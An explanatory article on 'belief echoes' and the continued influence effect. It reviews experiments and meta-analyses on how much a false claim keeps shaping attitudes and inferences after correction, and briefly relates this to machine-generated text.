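# Belief echoes: why false claims keep their influence after correction, and what this means for machine-written text

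## What is a belief echo, and how is it measured?

A belief echo is the effect that a false claim still has on someone's attitudes after they accept that it is false. Suppose a voter reads that a city council candidate took a bribe from a builder. The next day, the newspaper retracts the story and reports that there was no bribe. The voter believes the correction but still rates the candidate a little lower than if the story had never appeared.

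The political scientist Emily Thorson called this lingering effect a "belief echo." She ran three experiments with negative political information and found the effect even when the correction immediately followed the false claim (Thorson, 2016, *Belief Echoes*).

The definition depends on the difference between beliefs and attitudes. A belief, in this context, is a judgement about whether a claim is true. An attitude is how much someone likes, trusts or supports a person or policy. Much thinking about free speech assumes that an attitude based on a false belief will return to its old level once the belief is gone. Thorson and Stohler (2018) point out in *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace* that the "marketplace of ideas" theory in American constitutional law assumes people can discard a bad idea without any lasting effect on their attitudes. They regard belief echoes as evidence against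 that assumption, though not as enough in themselves to justify regulating speech.

A correction is any message that an earlier claim is false. Some corrections are bare retractions ("it is not true that arson caused the fire"), while others also explain why the claim was wrong. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) calls the second kind refutations.

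### Related effects

Psychologists study several other effects that are easy to confuse with belief echoes. The closest is the continued influence effect, the broader finding that corrected information still affects people's reasoning, judgements or attitudes. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) describes and uses the classic test, in which people read a news report about a warehouse fire. The report first blames carelessly stored flammable liquids and later withdraws that explanation. When researchers then ask what could have caused the explosions, many readers still mention the liquids, even though they remember the report accurately.

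The review chapter *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020) classes the belief echo as a version of the continued influence effect that concerns attitudes rather than inferences about causes. Usage varies. In *Using narratives to correct politically charged health misinformation* (2024), Lillie, Ratcliff and colleagues use "continued influence" only when people still believe the false claim, and "belief echo" only when they no longer do. Ecker and colleagues also use "continued influence" when people accept the correction. By their definition, every belief echo is a case of continued influence, but a reader who rejects the correction shows continued influence without a belief echo.

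The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate a statement as truer if one has encountered it before. It concerns belief rather than liking, and it doesn't depend on a correction. Ecker and colleagues report that people who have already seen the sentence "Deer meat is called veal" find it more plausible than a similar new sentence, even if they know that the right word is venison. The effect is partly explained by processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to take in. People may treat that ease as a sign of truth.

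Belief perseverance means continuing to hold a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. The psychologists Lee Ross and Craig Anderson led some participants to think that risk-loving firefighters do better at their jobs, and others to think that they do worse. Both groups then learned that the evidence they had seen was made up, but many participants kept believing in the link. In a belief echo, by contrast, people stop believing the false claim but keep the attitude it produced.

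A backfire effect occurs when a correction leaves people more convinced of a false claim than they would have been without it. For example, a parent might read a fact-check of a vaccine rumour and become more confident that the rumour is true. Researchers now think backfire effects are rare. A belief echo is a much milder failure, because the correction may have mostly worked.

In the sleeper effect, a message that people first discounted gains influence over time. For example, a voter discounts an attack advertisement because the candidate's opponent paid for it. Some weeks later, the voter's memory of who paid has faded or is no longer linked to the message, and the advertisement has more influence than it had on the first day. A belief echo, by contrast, can be present within minutes of the correction and need not grow.

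### The three-group design

Researchers measure belief echoes by comparing groups of people, because nobody can observe how our voter would have rated the candidate without the false story. They assign participants to the groups at random so that, apart from chance, the groups differ only in what they read. The never-exposed group does not see the false claim, the exposed group sees it without a correction, and the corrected group sees both the claim and the correction.

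The never-exposed group usually reads something harmless in place of the claim, so everyone does a similar task. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) gave participants 27 short statements about a man called John. In one experiment, the damaging statement was that John had an affair with his best friend's wife, while the control group read that he went to a fancy restaurant and could not pronounce the menu items. The control group also saw the restaurant story retracted, so the act of retracting could not itself explain a difference between the groups.

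The averages of the three groups yield two measures:

correction effect = exposed − corrected

remaining effect = never exposed − corrected

*Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) defines the same two comparisons and calls the remaining effect the "misinformation persistence effect". The correction effect is how far the correction moved people, and the remaining effect is how far they still are from people who never encountered the claim.

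Here is an invented example, in which participants rate the candidate from 0 (very unfavourable) to 100 (very favourable).

| Group | What the group read | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | A neutral article about the candidate | 60 |
| Exposed | An article with the bribery claim | 35 |
| Corrected | The bribery claim, then the correction | 55 |

The false claim lowers the candidate's score by 25 points (60 − 35). Exposed minus corrected is 35 − 55, or −20. This is negative only because a high score on this scale is good for the candidate; on a scale of belief in the bribe, the same subtraction would give a positive number. Researchers normally set the sign so that a successful correction is positive, which makes the correction effect 20 points. The remaining effect is 60 − 55, or 5 points. These two effects always add up to the original damage, here 20 + 5 = 25, so the correction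 has repaired four fifths of it.

Points on different rating scales are hard to compare, so researchers convert them into effect sizes. The usual effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. A close relative, g, adjusts slightly for small samples. If the standard deviation in the example is 20, the correction effect is d = 20/20 = 1.0 and the remaining effect is d = 5/20 = 0.25.

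A correction can work very well and still leave an echo. If ratings follow a bell curve, these numbers mean that the average corrected reader rates the candidate higher than about 84 percent of readers who saw the claim without a correction, but lower than about 60 percent of people who never saw the claim.

Small effects also take large experiments to detect. By the standard calculation, a study with 17 people in each group has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d = 1.0. To have the same chance of detecting d = 0.25, it needs about 250 people in each group. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that a correction works but far too small to show whether the false claim still has some influence. If such an experiment reports "no significant remaining effect", that is weak evidence that the remaining effect is zero.

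Real results can look much worse than the invented ones. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) studied debriefing, in which researchers tell participants, usually at the end of a study, that the material was false. Participants who had read false claims about COVID-19 vaccines were 14.3 percentage points more hesitant about vaccination than participants who had read placebo content. Those who were debriefed before answering were still 8.4 points more hesitant than the placebo group. The correction effect was therefore 5.9 points, which was smaller than the remaining effect and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

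### Why the two measures must stay apart

Confusing the two measures has caused problems in published research. In 2023 Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) on corrections of false claims about science. They gave the effects that remained after correction a negative sign and averaged them with the correction effects. The result was d = 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were on average not successful.

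Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. No one would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, make the same objection. For the invented candidate, averaging a repair of 1.0 with a remainder of 0.25, counted as negative, would give (1.0 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375, which measures neither the repair nor the remainder.

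Chan and Albarracín reply that they were asking whether corrections eliminate a misconception, not just whether they reduce it, and that they had little choice given the available experiments. Only 28 percent of the experiments provided both measures, while 45 percent provided only a correction effect and 27 percent only a remaining effect. This describes the field fairly, but the average still doesn't measure how well corrections work or how much of a misconception remains afterward.

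### What happens when a group is missing

To detect an echo, an experiment needs a group that never saw the false claim, as a baseline for measuring how much of the claim's influence remains after correction. Without that group, it can show only that the correction changed something. Lillie and colleagues' experiment had no such group. In the spring of 2020, they showed 469 Americans a false report that the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, had changed its position on whether COVID-19 spreads through surfaces. One group then read a factual correction, another read a correction in the form of a story with a happy ending, and a third read no correction.

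Belief in the claim, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 5.60 without a correction, 4.86 after the factual correction and 4.02 after the story. Ratings of the CDC's competence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly differed, at 3.75, 3.71 and 3.78. The false report may have damaged the agency's reputation without either correction repairing it, which would be a large remaining effect, or it may never have damaged the agency's reputation. The data fit both explanations equally well. Lillie and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline among the study's limitations, yet they also conclude that stories deal better with belief echoes, even though the experiment could not establish that there was an echo.

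A study that leaves out the exposed group can detect a remaining effect but can't show how much the correction helped. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes a common two-group design of this kind, which compares corrected participants with participants who never saw the false claim. A 5-point gap between them might be what is left of a 25-point effect after a good correction, or it might be the whole original effect after a useless one.

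Instead of using a never-exposed group, researchers can ask the same people for a rating before showing them the false claim. Chan and Albarracín accept this comparison in their definition. However, people may remember their first answer and try to be consistent with it, and the method does not work for a fictional candidate about whom nobody has an opinion yet.

### Why belief and attitude need separate questions

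Even with all three groups, a lower average rating among corrected readers does not establish a belief echo, because some of them may not believe the correction. In the invented example, the 5 points that remain could mean that every corrected reader accepts the correction but still rates the candidate 5 points lower, which would be a belief echo. The average would also be 5 points lower if four in five readers recovered completely and one in five rejected the correction and stayed 25 points down. In that case there would be no echo, because the whole difference would come from people who still think that the candidate took a bribe.

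To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask about the fact and the person separately. Mickelberg and colleagues measured how much participants liked John with eleven items such as "This person is warm". In the experiment about the affair, they also asked participants to rate from 0 to 10 how likely it was that he was having one. In the experiment that Thorson and Stohler describe, the correction eliminated belief in the false claim, but participants who had seen the claim still rated the candidate lower, and both results are needed to show a belief echo.

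Clayton and colleagues' vaccine result is evidence of continued influence but not of a belief echo in Thorson's sense, because they take the remaining hesitancy as a sign that participants still believed the false claims. It is also unclear whether Lillie and colleagues' corrected readers show a belief echo, since even the more successful correction left average belief at the midpoint of the scale.

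It is safer to measure a belief echo by comparing the whole corrected group with the whole never-exposed group, and to check that the corrected group believes the claim no more than the never-exposed group does. Looking only at participants who say they accept the correction undoes the random assignment. People who readily accept that a candidate is innocent may have liked the candidate more to begin with, so comparing them with the whole never-exposed group could hide a real echo.

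### Synthetic text and public defences

Synthetic text is text generated or paraphrased by a language model, a computer program trained on large amounts of writing. Public epistemic defences are the ways a public resists and corrects falsehoods: people's own judgement, fact-checks, labels, moderation on online platforms, and trusted sources. Many of these defences act only after a false claim has reached its readers, and a belief echo is harm that remains even when the correction succeeds. Language models make it easy to produce, reword and repeat false claims, so the public may have more claims to correct and more echoes afterwards.

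## Do people still think worse of someone after an accusation is withdrawn?

People often still think worse of a politician they have just heard of. The evidence is mixed for ordinary strangers, and a large study of well-known politicians in a real election found almost no effect.

The finding is older than the term "belief echo." In *Beliefs Don't Always Persevere*, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler describe a 2007 experiment in which Michael Cobb had participants read a biography of a fictitious politician and a mock newspaper article implying that he had broken campaign finance law. A second article explained that someone else had made an accounting error and there had been no violation. Participants acknowledged that the politician was completely innocent but still rated him lower than a control group did.

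In the other experiment, John Bullock falsely described a hypothetical Republican Senate candidate as holding unpopular positions on education and the environment. He then told participants that the experimenter had made this up. The false description still increased their disapproval of the candidate, most of all among Democrats. Few corrections outside a laboratory can be this conclusive, because a newspaper that withdraws a story about a real politician cannot say it made the story up.

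### Thorson's two kinds of echo

Thorson had some participants read a false claim that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon. According to Mickelberg and colleagues, those who read the claim and its correction rated the candidate lower than those who never read the claim. In her 2013 dissertation, Thorson distinguishes two ways such an effect arises.

An affective echo arises largely unconsciously when a charge affects feelings more strongly than its correction does. In the bribery example, the story made the voter dislike the candidate. The voter believed the correction, but it did not improve their feelings toward the candidate as much as the story had worsened them. Research on first impressions fits this account. *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes experiments that measured people's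 spontaneous reactions to photographs. People often kept reacting in line with a first impression even after they no longer explicitly believed it.

A cognitive echo comes from conscious reasoning. For example, a voter accepts that a candidate took no bribe but thinks that someone accused of bribery has probably done something else wrong. This reasoning is sound only if dishonest politicians are falsely accused more often than honest ones. If a rival would have made up the story about any opponent, it is no evidence of wrongdoing by the candidate.

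Thorson found affective echoes across party lines, while cognitive echoes were more likely when the false claim supported a person's existing political views. For example, a Democrat is more likely to suspect a Republican of further misconduct than to suspect a fellow Democrat.

Later papers summarise Thorson's results on party differently. Mickelberg and colleagues write that the echo appeared only when participants opposed the candidate's party. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, conclude more narrowly from her work that the echo may disappear when people deliberate before judging a candidate of their own party. The narrower version fits better with Thorson's statement that affective echoes cross party lines. It also suggests that deliberation mainly helps people who would like to clear the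 candidate.

*Misinformation and the Justification of Socially Undesirable Preferences* gives a reason why party may not be the only factor. A voter who opposes a candidate because of the candidate's race, but does not want to admit it, can cite a false charge of misconduct as a respectable reason. The voter is therefore motivated to dismiss the correction. The charge's continued influence would not be a belief echo, because the voter would not have accepted the correction.

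Belief echoes give politicians an incentive to spread false charges, since a charge can do damage even if fact-checkers refute it immediately. In two further experiments, Thorson found that making false claims also hurts the politicians who make them. She also warns in her 2016 article that fact-checkers who publicise a false charge may do some harm to the person they are trying to clear.

### Twenty-seven fictional candidates

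Cohen and colleagues ran the most thorough test of false accusations against politicians. They invented 27 candidates for the US Senate, the House of Representatives and state governorships, and based each candidate's story on a false accusation against a real politician. The accusations included bribery, election fraud, racism and sexual harassment.

Participants read a short biography of each candidate, usually with some vague policy positions, and then saw two mock social media posts about the candidate. For a third of the candidates, the first post made an accusation and the second, from what looked like a verified news organisation, refuted it and explained how the false story arose, either through a misunderstanding or through deliberate fabrication. For another third, a neutral post followed the accusation, and for the rest both posts were neutral. Different participants saw different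 candidates accused, so differences between the candidates' biographies could not explain the results.

Participants rated each candidate on a feeling thermometer (a scale from cold to warm) right after reading the posts and again 20 to 30 minutes later. They also chose between pairs of candidates as if voting. In the second experiment, they repeated the ratings and choices after two days. The analyses included 437 people in the first experiment and 517 in the second, of whom 402 supplied data after two days.

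Participants rated candidates lower if a post had accused and then cleared them than if nobody had accused them. The table shows the remaining effects as d values. The last two columns include only candidates whose posts the participant later identified correctly.

| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 1, posts remembered | Experiment 2, posts remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating at once | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
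| Rating after 20–30 minutes | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Rating after two days | – | 0.27 | – | 0.34 |
| Choice after 20–30 minutes | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22* |
| Choice after two days | – | 0.22 | – | 0.11* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Each participant rated all three kinds of candidate, so d here is the average difference between a person's own ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. It is not directly comparable with a d between separate groups.

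An early pilot with 150 people gives a better idea of the size of the effect. They rated cleared candidates at 52.9 on average and never-accused candidates at 62.2. When they had to choose between a cleared candidate and a never-accused one, they picked the cleared candidate 46.7 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no effect. The researchers later revised the materials over several rounds of piloting, partly to make sure each accusation lowered ratings, so the final results reflect the effect of effective accusations rather than typical ones.

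The effect of refuted accusations fell from about 0.5 to 0.27, but the effect of unrefuted accusations shrank even faster. Refuted accusations did about a quarter as much damage as unrefuted ones right after the posts, and about two fifths as much at the later ratings. People were losing their strong first reactions to all the accused candidates, and the refutations made less of a difference than they had at first.

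Cohen and colleagues used the memory test to check whether the effect remains simply because people remember the charge and forget that someone refuted it. For each candidate, participants had to pick out the two posts they had seen from four possibilities. Recognising the candidate didn't help, because participants had seen every candidate before. When the researchers looked only at candidates whose posts participants had identified correctly, the effect remained in every set of ratings. The results for participants' choices were less clear. In the second experiment, only 49 people had enough correctly remembered pairs for the analysis, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably.

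Forgetting therefore cannot be the whole explanation. After two days, participants did remember accusations better than the matching neutral posts (d = 0.37), but they remembered refutations no better than the neutral posts matched to those. The test showed only that participants recognised the refutation, so some of the remaining effect may come from participants who did not believe it rather than from a belief echo.

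### Who was more affected

In both experiments, the remaining effect was larger among people who said they trusted their intuition about what is true, people who knew less about how digital media work, and younger people. The correlations were weak. The strongest was for trust in intuition, at 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second, so it accounted for about 8 and 2 percent of the variation between people. The correlations for digital knowledge and age were between 0.11 and 0.15.

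Republicans were just as willing as Democrats to revise their view of a candidate after a refutation, although they did worse at telling true headlines from false ones in a separate test. Cohen and colleagues suggest that Republicans may have seen more false political news outside the laboratory, whereas everyone in the experiment read the same posts.

These findings apply only to participants' immediate ratings. People who showed a large effect for one set of candidates tended to show it for another set too, but not in their later ratings and choices. None of the characteristics reliably predicted who would still be affected after a delay. The result for age also may not apply to older people in general, since those who take part in online studies may be unusually comfortable with digital media.

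### Studies that found no echo

Experiments about private individuals have been less consistent. Mickelberg and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Ecker and Rodricks in which participants read about the behaviour of a fictitious university student, including that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument. After this claim was retracted, participants thought no worse of him than if they had never read it. A 2024 study by Mickelberg's group, which asked participants to update their ratings repeatedly as they read, also found no echo. According to Cohen and colleagues, there were even some signs of overcorrection, with people thinking better of the accused man than if he had never been accused.

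Repeated ratings may draw people's attention to whatever they read last, which here was the retraction. In the 2025 experiments about the man called John, participants therefore gave ratings only at the end. Each experiment used a different false claim and had about 300 participants, or 100 per group. The table shows the change in John's likability compared with the control group. Every participant also read a second statement, and the last column shows how well a separate group of raters thought it explained the false claim.

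| False claim | Change without retraction | Change after retraction | Fit of second statement (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 | 4.94 |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 | 4.40 |
| Cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree | −0.69 | +0.08 | 5.60 |

About a fifth of the original damage remained after retraction for both the affair and the dog, but only the dog claim's remaining effect was statistically detectable. That claim had done twice as much damage to begin with, so a fifth of it was easier to detect. The remaining effect for the affair was about d = 0.2, and a study would need roughly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of finding a difference that small. Of the three experiments, only the one about the chestnut tree seems to show full recovery.

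Mickelberg and colleagues tested whether the two null results were strong enough evidence that any remaining effect was negligible, and found that they were not. The average estimate across the three experiments was −0.13, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.09. That range includes both zero and an effect as large as the one for the dog. The researchers suggest that the true effect on impressions of people may be very small, in which case studies of the usual size would produce this mix of results.

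Even the result for the dog is not clearly a belief echo, because some participants in the corrected group may still have thought that John kicked it. That group also gave more answers that relied on the false claim, for example when asked how the dog could have hurt its head.

### Does it matter whether the accusation fits with other information?

Mickelberg and colleagues set out to test whether a false claim keeps its influence after retraction when it fits with other things people know, which could explain the mixed results. In the warehouse story, withdrawing the claim about the liquids leaves the fire unexplained. But when a claim that a student slapped his girlfriend appears in a list of unrelated facts about him, it explains none of the others, so readers can drop it easily.

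The researchers added the second statement to create such a fit. Participants who read about the affair also read that John and his wife had met with a marriage therapist. Those who read about the dog also read that he and his wife had taken it to be treated for a head injury, and those who read about the tree also read that he now had a clear view of the river.

The results do not support the explanation. All three experiments included a statement that fitted the claim, but only one produced an echo. The fit was best for the claim about the tree, which left no effect, and worst for the claim about the dog, which left the largest effect. Three experiments are too few to show that a worse fit produces a larger echo, especially as the claims differed in other ways. No group read the false claim without the second statement, so the experiments could not measure how much difference the fit made.

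In a revised version of the explanation, a false claim's lasting effect depends on whether it fits beliefs people already hold about a group. This would account for Thorson's results on the opposing party and for another study by Mickelberg's group. In that study, a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression continued to harm people's impressions of a patient after it was retracted, perhaps because it matched a stigma about mental illness.

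Other findings count against the revised explanation. Ecker and Rodricks found no echo even when the accused man's name suggested a cultural background that people stereotypically associate with domestic violence. In Cohen and colleagues' study, the posts had little to do with party, and the accusations did no less harm among people who seemed to share the candidate's ideology. In the second experiment, a refuted accusation hurt candidates slightly more among these people. Supporters of the revised explanation could reply that many people distrust politicians of every party, so a story about corruption fits any of them. That is plausible, but neither set of experiments tested it.

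### False praise can also do harm

In three experiments with American students, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler found that false praise hurt a politician's standing after it was corrected. If false claims simply left a trace of their original influence, the praise should still have helped a little.

In the first experiment, 253 students read about Michael Davis, a fictitious state senator from Nevada. A false news story credited him with a bill that gave free college tuition and board to qualifying students. A correction then explained that the newspaper had confused him with another senator, Harold Davis. On a feeling thermometer with a maximum of 10, students who read only the senators' biographies gave Michael 6.6, those who also read the false story gave him 7.1, and those who read both the story and the correction gave him 5.8.

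One possible reason was that Michael looked worse next to Harold, who had sponsored the bill. In the second experiment, some of the 323 students therefore rated both men, while the others rated only Michael. The experiment also added a damaging false story, in which Michael had blocked the bill. Participants rated him after each stage.

| False story and who was rated | After the biography | After the false story | After the correction |
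|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, Michael alone | 6.6 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Praise, both men | 6.8 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Blame, Michael alone | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Blame, both men | 6.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |

False praise lowered Michael's rating more when participants rated him alone, so the comparison with Harold does not explain the drop. Among those participants, false praise lowered his final rating by 1.3 points and false blame by only 0.5. False blame left a detectable effect only when participants rated Michael alone, although the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

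The third experiment, with 997 students, tested whether people thought less of Michael because he could have sponsored the bill but had not. Some read a correction explaining that the bill passed before he entered the senate, but their ratings of him fell just as far.

Cobb and colleagues explain the pattern as overcorrection. People who learn that a story was false try to remove its influence from their judgement, but they have to guess how large that influence was. The researchers argue that people overestimate how much good news about a politician has swayed them and so correct too much, but underestimate the influence of bad news and correct too little. The experiments measured ratings, not these guesses, so the explanation remains an inference. Another possibility is that the students were simply disappointed, since they had just read that Michael had done something for people like them.

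### When to expect an echo

An accusation can leave a belief echo only if it first changes attitudes, and accusations against famous politicians may barely change them. Coppock, Gross and colleagues, including Thorson, ran eight experiments with about 17,600 participants during the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign (*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, 2023). The experiments had the full three-group design and used 21 false claims that were circulating at the time, together with the real fact-checks.

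Seeing the false claims raised people's belief in them by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the fact-checks then lowered it by 10.5. The false claims and the fact-checks each changed feelings about the politicians and groups involved by an average of less than a quarter of a point out of 100, so any remaining effect would have to be under half a point. Most Americans already had firm opinions about the people in these stories, so one more false claim gave them little reason to change.

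An echo is therefore most likely after a damaging accusation against a politician voters know little about, especially if those voters belong to another party or judge the candidate without much thought. A serious accusation against a private individual may leave a small echo, but this shouldn't be assumed. When false praise of a politician is corrected, the available evidence suggests that people think less of the politician than if the praise had never been given.

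Whether the accused was a politician or a private individual may not explain the different results, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Cohen and colleagues' participants read two posts about each of 27 candidates, while participants in the John experiments read 27 statements about one man. Cohen and colleagues suggest that keeping track of so many candidates made it harder for people to revise each impression. Better corrections do not account for the difference, since the posts about the candidates explained how the false story arose, while participants in the John experiments saw only a bare retraction. A direct test would make the same accusation against a politician and a private individual, withdraw it in the same words and use the same rating scale for both.

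## How much influence does false information keep after correction?

Corrections usually remove about half or more of a false claim's influence, but rarely all of it. One meta-analysis estimates the remaining effect at about a tenth of a standard deviation, while another estimates it at roughly one standard deviation. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in how researchers question people after the correction and score their answers.

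### The warehouse fire task

The experiments about political candidates and about John measured how much people liked someone. Many experiments on the continued influence effect instead measure how people explain an event. One is the warehouse fire task, which goes back to studies by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988) and Johnson and Seifert (1994). In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) ran Johnson and Seifert's version online with the original text.

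Participants read 15 short messages about the fire. They had to spend at least ten seconds on each and could not go back. In message 6, they read that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet might have played a part. In message 13, the corrected group read that the closet had been empty before the fire, while the uncorrected group read that the injured firefighters had left hospital. A third group also read the correction, followed by evidence of arson in message 14. In that message, the other two groups read that the storage hall contained stationery.

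Everyone then answered three sets of questions. Six questions required inferences, such as what could have caused the fumes or why the fire spread so quickly. Another six tested memory of facts, such as what business the firm was in. The last two tested whether participants remembered message 13.

The score for continued influence comes only from the inference questions. Coders gave an answer one point if it stated or strongly implied that the paint or gas cylinders had contributed to the fire, so each person could score from 0 to 6. For example, an answer saying that the fire spread because a gas cylinder exploded got a point, but one saying that there were many flammable things in the shop did not, because it didn't specifically mention the paint, the gas or the closet.

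The questions about message 13 test whether participants remembered the correction, since someone who missed it has no reason to stop blaming the gas cylinders. In Johnson and Seifert's laboratory study, 95 percent of those who read the bare correction could report it, but only a little over half of the online participants reported message 13 correctly. Connor Desai and Reimers suspect that many of the others remembered it but did not realise the question was about it.

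### How the form of the question changes the result

Open questions let people write their own explanations. In the closed version of the task, participants instead divided ten points among four given explanations for each inference question. For the explosions, the options were gas cylinders (the withdrawn claim), drums of liquid accelerant (which fit arson), chemicals in photocopiers (plausible but not in the story) and cooking equipment (which does not fit the story). Each participant's score was the total number of points they gave to the withdrawn claim, up to 60.

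Connor Desai and Reimers ran both versions twice, the second time with about twice as many people.

| Experiment | Questions | Participants | Did a bare correction detectably reduce use of the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Open | 78 | Yes |
| 1B | Closed | 75 | No |
| 2A | Open | 157 | No |
| 2B | Closed | 166 | Yes |

Open questions seemed better than closed ones at detecting the benefit of a correction in the first pair of experiments, but worse in the second. Some groups in the first pair had only about 20 people, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. Across all four experiments, the evidence that a correction helped was stronger with closed questions. Connor Desai and Reimers conclude that the benefit is fairly small when people write their own answers, which may be why earlier studies with small groups disagreed about whether a bare correction helps at all. In every experiment,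 participants who received a correction continued to use the claim.

The question format probably affects how much influence a study finds. A closed question mentions the gas cylinders again, which may make them seem more familiar, and participants may assume they should pick whichever option appeared in the story. An open question avoids both problems, but the answers depend more on what people can recall and are willing to type, and some participants left the study when they had to write.

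The wording of the options matters too. One closed question asked what was in the closet before the fire. Only about a quarter of the participants who had read a correction chose the right answer, that it was empty. In the uncorrected group, 86 percent chose the right answer, which for them was paint and gas cylinders. The question was meant to test memory of the report, but people who still relied on the withdrawn claim would also get it wrong.

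### What counts as zero?

People who mention gas cylinders after the correction may seem to be influenced by the withdrawn claim, but some might have mentioned them anyway, and it is not clear how often that would happen. In the second pair of experiments, a third group did not read message 6 and saw the claim only in the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. This group used the claim about as much as the group that read both messages.

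Both groups show continued influence when compared with a score of zero, but the comparison between them gives no sign that reading the claim first, as if it were true, made any difference. Connor Desai and Reimers take this as a hint that people search their memory for possible causes and fail to recall the correction, rather than holding on to their first explanation.

The experiment did not include a group that heard nothing about paint or gas, because the researchers expected that such people would rarely mention either under the strict scoring rules. That prediction is sensible, but such low scores would cause a problem when expressing the result as an effect size. If nearly everyone in that group scored zero, their scores would hardly vary, and the small standard deviation would make d large.

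Suppose that readers who never saw the false claim blame gas or paint in an average of 0.1 out of 6 answers, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and readers who saw the claim and its correction do so in 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The combined standard deviation is about 0.87, so the remaining effect is d = 1.4/0.87, or about 1.6. That is very large by the usual standards, even though the corrected readers blamed gas or paint in only a quarter of their answers. d is usually much smaller for ratings of a political candidate, because these vary widely even among people who have heard nothing bad about the candidate.

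### Two very different averages

In *Debunking* (2017), Chan, Jones, Hall Jamieson and Albarracín combined 52 effects from 6,878 participants and found a remaining effect of d = 0.75 to 1.06. In *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (2019), Walter and Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of r = −0.05. For groups of equal size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), so this correlation is equivalent to a d of about −0.1.

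If scores follow a bell curve, a remaining effect of 0.75 to 1.06 means that the average corrected person relies on the false claim more heavily than about 77 to 86 percent of people who never saw it. With an effect of 0.1, the figure is 54 percent, and with no effect it would be 50 percent. Walter and Tukachinsky's result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Both figures measure the influence that remains after correction, so the gap between them does not come from confusing that influence with the effect of the correction. In the 2017 meta-analysis, the correction effect was separate and larger, at d = 1.14 to 1.33.

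The choice of studies is a more likely reason. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, the 2017 meta-analysis drew on 20 experiments from just eight research reports, published between 1994 and 2015. With so few reports, the methods of a few research groups can shape the average. The experiments used false news stories, some about politics and others about accidents and crimes. Chan, Jones and Albarracín report in *Countering False Beliefs* (2017) that false political news had a larger initial effect and that correcting it also had a larger effect, but that false stories about fires, burglaries and other crimes were more persistent. A meta-analysis with many studies of warehouse fire stories would therefore tend to show a larger remaining effect than one with many studies of political claims.

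What the studies measured probably matters as well. The invented example above shows how counting mentions of gas cylinders can produce a very large d, and an average that includes such counts will be higher than one based mainly on ratings of belief or liking. Publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more easily, may also have inflated the 2017 figure. Chan and Albarracín say in a reply to Simmons that their earlier work could not fully resolve this bias. Neither meta-analysis tested these explanations against the other's data, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

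The 2017 figure is the better guide to how much influence remains when people read a short false news report in a laboratory and then explain the event or judge the people in it. Walter and Tukachinsky's figure covers false claims more broadly and shows that correction removes nearly all of their effect on average. Neither figure is an estimate of belief echoes. For a little-known politician, the experiments with 27 fictional candidates are more relevant than either average.

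### Do corrections of scientific claims work?

The dispute over Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis is largely about what counts as a successful correction. The meta-analysis covered 205 effects and 60,861 participants. *Reporting Summary* (Chan, 2023) explains that it included both claims participants already knew and claims they first met in the experiment, and that the outcomes were beliefs or attitudes. The average effect was originally d = 0.19. It fell to 0.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26, after the researchers fixed errors in their data.

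Chan and Albarracín object that they used an established statistical method to combine the correction effect with the negative of the remaining effect, rather than simply averaging them. Simmons found that the choice of method makes almost no difference, because the simple average of all the effects is also 0.11.

For example, the candidate's rating fell by 25 points after the bribery story. If both effects have equal weight, these are the combined scores for different corrections.

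| Points repaired | Points of damage left | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 25 | −12.5 |

A score of zero means that the correction repaired half the damage. Chan and Albarracín also define zero as equal amounts of correction and persistence, but they add that a negative score would signal a backfire effect. That doesn't follow, because a correction that repairs 10 of the 25 points has helped and still gets a negative score.

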